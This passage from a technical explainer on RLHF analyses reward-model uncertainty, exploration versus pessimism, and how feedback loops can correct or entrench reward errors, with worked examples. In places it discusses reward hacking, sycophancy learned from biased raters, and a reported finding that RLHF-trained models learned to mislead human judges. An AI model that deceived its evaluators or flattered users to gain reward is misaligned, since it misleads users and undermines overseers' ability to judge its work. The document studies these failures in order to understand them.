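| Ensemble, average | 47.0% | 896 |
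| Ensemble, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM, λ = 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalty raised peak performance and delayed the decline, but the results depended heavily on its strength, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the method did about as well as an ordinary reward model, and at $\lambda = 50$ the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

PURM's uncertainty rises both when data is unfamiliar and when labels are inconsistent. It was higher on mathematics, legal questions and foreign-language text than on ordinary chat. When Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels, it rose until about half were reversed and then fell. Mixing these two causes makes it a poor guide for probing, because collecting more labels helps when the data is unfamiliar but not when raters disagree.

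Penalizing overlap can also fail to discourage extreme scores, which are a common sign of reward hacking. If all the standard deviations are 1, a response with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while one scored 5 units higher has an overlap of 0.04. At $\lambda = 10$ the penalties are 10 and 0.4. In Sun and colleagues' tests, however, penalizing overlap worked better than penalizing the standard deviation directly.

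When the reward is linear in known features, theory gives a more precise measure. Li and colleagues calculate a *confidence set*, a region of weight vectors that contains the true one with high probability. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value over that set:

$$\hat\theta\cdot\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big) \;-\; b\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{\mathcal{I}^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the policy's average feature vector, $v$ is the baseline, and $b$ is the radius of the set. In the earlier example with a standard error of 0.28 for flattery, five extra units of flattery incur a penalty of $1.4b$. One extra unit of helpfulness incurs only $0.06b$.

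Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, this penalty always grows as a policy moves further in a poorly covered direction. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such sets account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for uncertainty in the features from pretraining.

### How caution can stop learning

Penalizing uncertainty doesn't affect the data if the comparisons already exist. But if the pessimistic policy also generates the responses for the next comparisons, it can avoid uncertain responses and so leave them uncertain. The same problem occurs in cautious control, where it is called turn-off.

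Suppose a familiar response A has a known reward of 1, and a new response B has an estimated reward of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The reference policy produces each half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the adjustment is $\sigma^2/2\beta = 1.8$.

| Score used in training | B's score | Probability of B | Pairs that compare A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −0.6 | 0.00001% | 1 in 4.4 million |
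| Mean | 1.2 | 88% | 1 in 5 |
| Optimistic | 3.0 | Almost 100% | 1 in 240 million |

About 100 comparisons between A and B would reduce the variance from 0.36 to 0.036. If the estimate stayed at 1.2, B's pessimistic score would rise to 1.02 and exceed A's. But the pessimistic policy would take about 440 million rounds to collect those comparisons. The optimistic policy has a similar problem if it generates both responses, because nearly every pair contains B twice. Several exploration methods avoid this by taking the second response from another policy.

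Coste, Eisenstein, Sun and their colleagues all fitted their reward models once, on fixed data. Their results show that caution can protect a policy from a flawed reward model, but they don't show what happens when the cautious policy collects the data for the next reward model.

### Separate policies for labeling and release

The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to different policies. An exploratory policy supplies the responses for raters, and a cautious one serves users. Liu and colleagues provide a worked case in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. (The "dual" in the title refers to selecting both conversations and raters, not to dual control.) They start with a pool of prompts, each with two responses, and repeat four steps until the label budget runs out:

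1. Calculate how much each possible combination of a conversation and a rater would add to the preference information matrix.
2. Choose the combination that makes the determinant of the matrix largest.
3. Ask that rater which response is better.
4. Refit the reward weights.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so increasing it shrinks the volume of the confidence set. Statisticians call this *D-optimal design*. A new comparison with feature difference $z$ multiplies the determinant by

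$$1 + w\, z^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} z, \qquad w = c^2\sigma'(c\,\hat\theta\cdot z),$$

where $c$ is the rater's consistency. In the flattery example, the matrix contains 250 units of information about helpfulness and 12.5 about flattery. With $w = 0.25$, a pair that differs by one unit of flattery increases the determinant by 2%, while one that differs by one unit of helpfulness increases it by 0.1%. The method therefore asks about flattery. Once the labels are in, Liu and colleagues choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so the uncertainty that attracted labels now counts against a response.

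The released policy's shortfall from the best policy provably shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with five features, the shortfall followed this rate closely after about 700 labels. With 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 1.25, compared with 3.30 for random selection.

The evidence from language models covers only the selection of comparisons. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear reward on 3,072 features from a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 5,000 labels. From the two to four existing answers to each question, they then chose the one with the highest estimated reward, with no penalty for uncertainty. The chosen answers had an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection, and a larger batch size reduced this advantage to about half a point. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward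 Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) adds pessimism to this kind of choice, with a guarantee that depends on how well the comparisons cover the best responses.

Collecting comparisons where the reward is uncertain can make pessimism less important when choosing the final policy. When the learner can choose its own comparisons, Li and colleagues have it always select the most uncertain pair. Their final policy maximizes an average of the past reward estimates with no penalty for uncertainty, and its shortfall also shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. This works because the comparisons reduce uncertainty in every direction the features can represent. Pessimism is more valuable when developers can't collect that much data or can't choose it.

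In larger systems, the released policy is often greedy rather than pessimistic. Dong and colleagues train a main policy on all the data and explore with a second policy, the "enhancer", which varies the sampling temperature and selects from eight responses. Selection alone can make a response at most eight times as likely, so responses the main policy almost never writes remain rare. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the reference policy as the second policy when the initial data are diverse, and explores explicitly when they are not.

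### Paid raters and live users

When raters are paid, the main cost of a probe is the label, and a well-chosen probe can replace many ordinary labels. Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt, then use the infomax rule with an ensemble of 100 small reward networks to pick the pair that simulated raters compare. The policy itself trains on a single reward estimate. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000, although part of the saving came from updating the models online.

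The benefit of selection alone can be small. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on 6,400 selected comparisons was 70.4% accurate, compared with 69.0% for one trained on 6,400 random comparisons under the same update rule.

When live users see the responses, the quality of both matters. Li and colleagues measure the loss as the best response's reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown. Their rule for deployment first removes any response whose estimated reward is lower than another's by more than the uncertainty in the difference. It then shows the user the most uncertain pair of the remaining responses.

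For example, suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The uncertainty is 0.5 for the difference between the first two and 1.5 for any comparison with the third. A rule for paid raters would include the third response because comparisons with it are the most uncertain. The deployment rule removes the third response because it trails the first by 2, which is more than the uncertainty of 1.5. It then compares the other two. If the estimates are right, those two responses average 0.1 less reward than the best response, while the first and third would average 1 less.

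Developers can't fully separate the exploratory policy from the released one when only live use provides the feedback they need. Paid raters can't report whether a user will come back next week, or which answer suits a particular user's taste. In a long conversation, the deployed policy's earlier responses also become part of each later prompt, so comparisons from an exploratory policy's conversations may not cover the situations the released policy creates. Developers can limit probes to a small share of conversations, but the users in those conversations still receive any bad responses that result.

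Li and colleagues' deployment rule avoids turn-off because it removes a response only when the data indicate that it is worse, whereas a pessimistic policy can reject a response merely because the data don't yet show that it is good. In the earlier example, the deployment rule would keep B and compare it with A immediately, even though B has a 37% chance of being worse if the learner's beliefs are correct and normally distributed.

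## Which reward errors does the loop correct, and which does it entrench?

Casper and colleagues predict that when developers train a reward model and a policy together, features with overestimated rewards will spread through the feedback data and features with underestimated rewards will disappear. They argue that errors can then accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses. They classify the problem as tractable, meaning that better RLHF methods could solve it.

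The process behind the prediction is *auto-induced distributional shift*, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behavior. They stress that such a shift is not inherently good or bad. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data, because drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. In RLHF, developers want the data to shift toward better responses, but the shifted data may no longer contain evidence of the reward model's errors.

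Krueger and colleagues also separate a change in the inputs from a change in how people react to a given input. Only the first kind matters here. Assume that raters' tastes stay fixed and that every label follows the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that reward errors come only from missing or scarce data. (Biased labels can confirm an error however well the data vary.)

### Underestimated responses

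Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), a paper in organizational research, described the second half of Casper and colleagues' prediction long before RLHF. It named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. A learner that repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, because it stops trying them. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options.

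The effect appears even in simple averages. Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. A learner tries each once, then uses a third trial on the option that did better, or on the first option if they tied. The first option's true mean reward is 0.5, but the expected value of its observed average is 0.4375. If its first trial gives 1, the learner tries it again and its average tends to fall back toward 0.5. But if its first trial gives 0 and the other option gives 1, the learner never tries it again and its average stays at 0.

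*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two general conditions, the average of each option's observed payoffs is too low in expectation. The first condition is that a higher average for an option never makes the learner less likely to choose it. The second is that when the learner passes over an option, that option's past payoffs don't affect which of the others it chooses. Even then, an option's average isn't too low in expectation if the number of times the learner tries it doesn't depend on its payoffs.

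An idealized RLHF policy would meet both conditions if each response's score were the average of its own ratings. The exact solution to the RLHF objective would then give higher-scoring responses more probability, and changing one response's score would not change the relative odds of the others. Real reward models learn from comparisons and share parameters across responses, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the mechanism still applies.

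The KL penalty makes low-scoring responses rarer without eliminating them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists even when sampling is only reduced, not stopped. In one example, a learner samples a payoff with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, because ten new samples shrink an initial average of 1 to about 0.17 in expectation, while one new sample shrinks an initial average of −1 only to −0.67.

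The bias disappears in the long run if sampling continues. Bayesian learning helps only partly. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average, but with normal distributions most learners still end up too pessimistic, balanced by a minority who are too optimistic by a larger amount.

In RLHF, the length of the long run depends on $\beta$. In the earlier example, the prompt's plain, padded and unusual responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. This time, the reward model scores the unusual response −1 instead of 2.

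At $\beta = 1$, the policy still gives the unusual response about 0.8% of the time, so about 16 of 1,000 pairs compare it with something else. The reward model predicts that the response will win about 2 of those comparisons, but it wins about 12, so the next fit raises the response's score. At $\beta = 0.1$, the response's probability is about $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$, and about one pair in 3 billion contains it. Sampling from the policy would not correct this error with any realistic number of pairs.

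Smaller underestimates can be harmless. At $\beta = 0.1$, what matters is whether the score falls below that of the plain response, which is 1:

| Score of the unusual response (true reward 2) | Its probability | Pairs that compare it with another response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 92% | 1 in 7 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1 in 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 1 in 900 |
| 0 | 0.0004% | 1 in 130,000 |
| −1 | 0.00000002% | 1 in 3 billion |

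Underestimating the best response's reward by half a unit leaves it in first place, and raters keep judging it. Underestimating it by one and a half units nearly removes it from the data. So the second half of the prediction holds for underestimates that put a response well below the other responses, relative to $\beta$.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the hot stove effect but keeps the learner using poor options for longer. A stronger KL penalty has the same tradeoff. Even with a perfect reward model, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ earns an average reward of only 1.03 on this prompt, compared with almost 2 at $\beta = 0.1$.

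### How likely a bad start is

A score of −1 can arise by chance. If the first batch contains 20 pairs from the reference policy, there is a 9% chance that the unusual response appears but loses every comparison, and a 14% chance that raters never compare it with anything else. With 100 pairs, these chances fall to about 1 in 2,000 and about 1 in 20,000, respectively.

This is why Kim and colleagues can argue that the loop corrects itself if its batches are large enough. They prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that the number of labels needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case when all the data comes from the initial policy. At these rates, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes twice as many labels with the loop and 100 times as many with the initial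 policy's data.

The proof therefore rules out a bad start by assumption. It also assumes that the ideal policy's responses vary in every feature direction, which is hard to satisfy when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy in the example gives the unusual response 99.9% of the time, so its responses barely vary.

Developers rarely collect 100 comparisons for one prompt. Many prompts get a single pair, so a response's score depends mostly on comparisons between responses to other prompts.

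### Overestimated responses

The first half of the prediction seems less worrying, because a response that spreads through the data is also evaluated more often. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this *corrective feedback* in *DisCor*. In a one-step problem, a learner tends to choose the actions it overrates, observes their true rewards, and lowers its estimates.

This works if raters give absolute scores. Suppose the reward model scores the padded response 3 instead of 0.5, and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1. The policy produces the padded response, and ten ratings of it average about 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.3, which rules out a score of 3.

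Kumar and colleagues show that corrective feedback can fail in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that fits its estimate for one state partly to its own estimates for later states. If a later estimate is wrong, visiting the earlier state more often doesn't correct the earlier estimate. In their simulation, the error at a state often grew as the learner visited it. When the learner observed true values instead, errors shrank until training converged.

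Comparisons have a similar weakness. Raters' choices are real evidence, but only about how two responses compare, and the scores of both may be wrong. If the policy alternates between two padded responses that the reward model overrates by the same 2.5 units, the predicted gap between them is correct. Raters choose each one as often as the model predicts, so neither score changes.

In the three-response example, suppose the padded response scores 3 and the other two have their correct scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the padded response so often that only about one pair in 77,000 contains anything else. At $\beta = 1$, about 34% of pairs compare it with another response, so the error is easy to correct.

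In adaptive control, Borkar and Varaiya's learner could never settle on a model that overstated the best achievable reward, because the rewards it received would have fallen short of the model's prediction. This result changes when the learner receives only comparisons, since it doesn't observe the level of the reward. It can then settle on the padded response and indefinitely predict a reward of 3 while receiving 0.5.

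Overestimates are also common among the responses a policy favors, even though averages of adaptively collected data tend to be too low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) explains how both can happen. The negative bias applies to an option fixed in advance and measured at a fixed time. Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds a positive bias, because luck helps decide which option that is, so the total bias can be positive or negative.

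Policy optimization favors responses with high scores. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score is too high by 0.53 on average. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of that size multiplies the odds of the top-scoring response by about 200 relative to a correctly scored one. Training therefore favors responses whose scores are too high, and comparisons among those responses may not reveal the errors.

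### What correction requires

Comparisons can correct the score for a disputed feature only if the feature varies within pairs, since a feature that both responses share adds nothing to the information matrix. For example, comparisons between two padded responses can correct the scores for wording or tone, but not the score for padding.

Drawing the second response from outside the current policy can restore that variation. If it comes from the reference policy in the overestimation example, 65 of 100 pairs compare the padded response with something else. The reward model predicts that the padded response will win about 57 of those 65 comparisons, but it wins about 24, so a single small batch exposes the error. Sampling from the reference policy also corrects the underestimate, as it does in Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm.

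People have a similar protection against the hot stove effect. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* explains that friends and employers expose people to activities they would have avoided, which can correct a bad first impression. This works because someone else chose the activity. Likewise, the opponent's responses in RLHF must not depend on the reward model's current errors.

The previous policy meets this requirement only briefly. If it mostly gave the unusual response, then in the first round after the error appears, raters prefer that response to the padded one 82% of the time, while the reward model predicts 27%. If developers don't retrain on those labels before changing opponents, the next opponent also pads its answers, and raters no longer compare padded responses with the unusual one. Li and Yan's algorithm also changes the opponent, but it adds a bonus that steers the new policy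 toward responses whose advantage is uncertain.

Old comparisons can correct reward errors, as a good opponent can. When the reference policy writes both responses, about 45% of pairs compare the padded response with something else. A first batch of 200 pairs therefore contains about 90 comparisons that contradict a score of 3, and a reward model fitted to the whole dataset can't easily assign that score. Developers who train only on recent rounds lose this protection. Kim and colleagues' method discards earlier batches, but its guarantee depends on each new batch being large and varied enough on its own.

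A reward model that can't fit every response well has to give up accuracy on some to gain it on others, so it matters how much weight old data gets. Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that as the policy moves away from the training data, the ordinary fit becomes inconsistent, meaning that more data of the old kind would not correct it for the new policy. They repeatedly refit the reward model with *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses. This method needs no new labels and produced better policies than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot datasets.

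Importance weighting helps with overestimates more than with underestimates. In the underestimation example at $\beta = 0.1$, exact weights would multiply the influence of an old comparison between the unusual and plain responses by about $6 \times 10^{-9}$, because the current policy almost never produces that pair. The old comparisons that could correct the underestimate would therefore have practically no effect. Weighting also can't help with a feature that never varied in the old comparisons.

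Finally, the policy has to be able to act on a corrected reward. Suppose raters' comparisons with the reference policy restore the unusual response's score to 2. The exact solution immediately makes the unusual response the most common one. But PPO learns from responses that the current policy samples. If training continues from a policy that gives the unusual response with probability $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$, PPO would need about 6 billion samples, on average, to sample that response once. Restarting from the reference policy avoids the problem, because one sample in 20 is then the unusual response. The iterated method that Asghari and colleagues tested restarts this way each round. A loop that keeps training the latest policy can have an accurate reward model and still not recover, unless training on other responses happens to make the missing one more likely.

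### Generalization between responses

These examples treat the three responses as unrelated, which makes errors look more permanent than they usually are. A comparison between two responses also changes the scores of others with similar features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive the size of that change. Suppose only the last layer of the reward model is trainable, and one gradient step uses a comparison that $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. The score of some other response $\bar y$, with features $\bar h$, changes by

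$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\;\sigma\big(r(y_l) - r(y_w)\big)\;\bar h\cdot(h_w - h_l),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the features of the winner and the loser. The middle factor is the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite result, so surprising results cause larger changes. The last factor is positive if $\bar y$ resembles the winner more than the loser.

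This can raise the score of a response that the policy never produces. Suppose the unusual response is better because it gives a specific example, and the reward model hasn't learned that raters value specific examples. It can learn this from comparisons on other prompts. If that raises the unusual response's score from −1 to 1, the score matches the plain response's, and the unusual response again appears in about one pair in seven. Direct comparisons can then correct the rest of the error.

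The same mechanism can make an underestimate worse, even with unbiased labels. Give each response two features, one for being specific and one for being informal, and let the unusual response have both, so that $\bar h = (1, 1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and comparisons that the reward model considers even, two results have opposite effects:

| Winner | Loser | Feature difference | Change in the unusual response's score |
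|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and formal (1, 0) | Vague and formal (0, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.05 |
| Vague and formal (0, 0) | Vague and informal (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −0.05 |

The second change is a mistake if raters dislike informality only in vague answers. A reward model with one weight for each feature can't represent that condition. If the policy's remaining informal answers are all vague, each new batch lowers the score of the specific, informal answer that raters would have liked best.

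People fall into the same kind of trap. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studies "learning traps", false beliefs that remain stable despite long experience. In one task, participants decided which cartoon bees to approach, and only a combination of two features marked the harmful ones. Most participants learned this rule when they saw the outcome for every bee, but fewer than a quarter did when they saw outcomes only for the bees they approached. Most of the others relied on a single feature, so they also avoided harmless bees. The trap persisted through several interventions that Rich and Gureckis had expected to reduce it.

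Generalization also depends on the type of reward model. Razin and colleagues compare ordinary reward models with the implicit ones in DPO, which calculate a response's reward from the probability the policy gives it. An ordinary model scores a response mainly by its features, which tend to reflect meaning. Implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

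To test this, the team trained both types to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then paraphrased the responses. The ordinary models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This test was extreme, with very few distinct responses, but the implicit models were also worse on paraphrases and translations in broader tests. They matched or beat the ordinary models when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code. A DPO loop may therefore be less able to recover a missing response from comparisons between differently worded ones.

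Overestimates also generalize across prompts. If the reward model learns from a few unrepresentative comparisons that length is good, it raises the scores of long answers to every prompt. At first this makes the error easier to correct, because comparing a long and a short answer to any prompt provides evidence about the weight the model puts on length. One comparison on each of 100 prompts can reveal as much as 100 comparisons on one prompt. But if the policy starts giving long answers to every prompt before developers retrain the reward model, that evidence disappears. The amount the policy changes between refits therefore matters, as well as the number of labels developers buy. Researchers have begun to measure the effect of repeated refitting directly, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

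## What happens when the labels are biased or the policy influences them?

The right comparisons eventually correct any error that the reward model can represent, as long as raters' choices follow the true rewards apart from random error. They don't correct a consistent bias in the raters' choices, because collecting more comparisons only measures that bias more precisely.

### Bias that fits the data perfectly

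Suppose raters give every answer that agrees with the user a bonus of 0.5, whether or not the user is right. A reward model that adds 0.5 to the true reward of every agreeing answer then predicts all the raters' choices correctly. Exploration can't expose the error, because no comparison contradicts the reward model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^5$, or about 150.

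In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this problem for prompts in which the user holds a false belief, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. The reward model can learn how much raters like agreement only from "mixed pairs", in which one response agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when their average log-odds of winning a mixed pair is positive.

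The average log-odds can favor one response while the win rate favors the other. If agreement wins 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall. But the strong rejections in the remaining 10% bring the average log-odds down to $0.9(0.41) + 0.1(-4.60) = -0.09$, so the reward model slightly favors correction.

Weak optimization makes agreement more common when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than other responses. Strong optimization depends more on the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even when its average reward is lower.

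To measure the tilt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the best-scoring of $N$ responses produced more agreement as $N$ grew, and on the others it produced less. The experiment tests only one round of optimization and doesn't show how much of the tilt came from the raters, since a reward model can also acquire one from limited data or poor generalization.

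The proposed correction lowers the reward for agreeing answers on these prompts by just enough to stop optimization from increasing agreement. It needs a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, because the comparisons don't contain that information.

Treating unreliable labels as random noise can also be a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

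### The least-wrong model

A reward model can easily represent a constant bonus for agreement. Other label biases may lie outside the class of functions being fitted, which would violate the realizability assumption in the regret proofs. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes what learning can converge to in that case. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a learner's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best available fit to the data those actions produce.

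For a single learner that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the best-fitting parameters minimize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot|a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $Q_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The weights $\pi(a)$ make accuracy matter most for the actions the learner takes most often.

In one example, a seller can charge a price $p$ of 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that average sales are $a - bp$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5, but the only line through both points is $42 - 4p$, which is outside those ranges.

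If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line for sales is $40 - 3p$. This line predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the seller tries charging 10. After enough sales at 10, every line that fits them predicts more revenue at the low price. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other, and believes that sales are $40 - \tfrac{10}{3}p$. The seller then expects about 66.7 in revenue from either price, but a price of 2 actually earns 68 and a price of 10 earns 20.

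Unlike the seller who got stuck at one price, this seller keeps testing both. The data would identify the true line if the seller were willing to consider it. (Incorrect equilibria can also persist when the model class contains the truth, as Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove for learners who generate too little variation.)

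Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behavior converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends this to a learner that keeps switching actions. Under an identification condition, if a short-sighted learner's action frequencies converge, they converge to such an equilibrium.

### Raters who overvalue a confident tone

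The same thing can happen in RLHF. In this invented example, a response can have one of three tones, and raters overvalue each step toward confidence by one unit:

| Tone | True reward | Reward implied by raters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | 1 | 2 |
| Overconfident | −1 | 1 |

The reward model has a single weight $w$ for confidence, so it scores the three tones $0$, $w$ and $2w$ and can't represent that the middle one is best. The reference policy uses each tone a third of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$.

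The best fit is $w = 2$ for comparisons of hedged with plain responses and $w = -1$ for comparisons of plain with overconfident ones. As $w$ rises, the policy becomes more confident and produces more pairs of the second kind, which push $w$ back down. With unlimited labels in every round, $w$ settles at $0.22$.

To separate the effect of biased raters from the effect of the single weight, we can calculate where the loop settles with and without each:

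| Raters | Reward model | Hedged | Plain | Overconfident | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A score for each tone | 12% | 87% | 2% | 0.85 |
| Biased | A score for each tone | 2% | 87% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Unbiased | One weight | 49% | 31% | 20% | 0.11 |
| Biased | One weight | 20% | 31% | 49% | −0.18 |

The bias alone does little harm here, because raters still like the plain tone best. Combined with the reward model's single weight, it makes the policy worse than the reference, whose average true reward is zero. Raters still see many examples of all three tones, so missing data doesn't cause this error. A more flexible reward model would remove most of the error, and better raters would remove the rest.

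Fresh data help somewhat. A reward model fitted only to the reference policy's responses would have $w = 0.43$, and a policy optimized against it would be overconfident 62% of the time, with an average true reward of −0.36. The loop reduces the error by refitting the reward model to the policy's current responses, but then stops improving.

### Stable is not the same as best

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss, they define two kinds of solution:

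$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A *performatively stable* model stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

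In their coin example, a feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model predicts this probability as $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, so its parameter $\theta$ also influences the coin. Retraining repeatedly gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$, which settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, whereas the lowest squared error is at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

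With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, successive fits from $\theta = 0$ give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approach 0.25. The squared error is lowest at $\theta = 0.33$, where it is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at 0.25. Predictions are exactly right on average at 0.25 and slightly too extreme at 0.33, but the larger value also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error overall.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

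$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least 1/2 and always 1 otherwise, so the fitted prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

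They also proved that a stable point must be close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model. When the response is stronger, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a problem in which retraining converges reliably to a point with the highest possible loss. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence of a good model.

### Repeated retraining in RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* applies this framework to preference learning. There, $\theta$ describes the reward model, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of prompts and responses that results from optimizing a policy against it. The paper argues that PPO generally violates the sensitivity condition, because a small change in reward can cause a large change in the policy. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem then no longer guarantees convergence at its stated rate.

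The tone example shows how this depends on $\beta$. Suppose developers fit each reward model only to the latest batch. At $\beta = 0.5$, each retraining near the stable point overshoots it but reduces the distance by about 12%. At $\beta = 0.25$, the policy reacts more strongly and the distance grows by about 74%. Keeping all the batches prevents this:

| Reward model | Latest batch only: weight | Overconfident responses | All batches: weight | Overconfident responses |
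|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 82% | 0.43 | 82% |
| 2 | −0.31 | 6% | 0.24 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 99% | 0.16 | 55% |
| 4 | −0.92 | under 0.1% | 0.15 | 55% |

The batches are the same size, and the first comes from the reference policy. With only the latest data, the policy swings between overconfidence and hedging. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

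But at $\beta = 0.25$, the stable policy that the loop converges to here has an average true reward of −0.25, worse than the reference. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes a stable reward model as one that would not be overoptimized. That is true only in the sense that the reward model remains the best fit to the raters' choices on its own policy's responses. Those choices may be biased, and even the best fit to them may be poor.

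Finding the performatively optimal reward model wouldn't solve this either, because performative optimality is defined by prediction loss rather than response quality. A reward model could get a low loss by leading the policy to produce pairs whose winner is easy to predict.

### When the policy changes the raters

In the tone example, the raters' bias is fixed. A policy can also change how people judge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people's error rate in judging answers to questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF with a reward model trained for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. The trained models became more convincing without becoming better at the task. If developers trained the next reward model on such judgments, its labels would be worse than before. Models optimized for an accurate reward misled people much less often,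 which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

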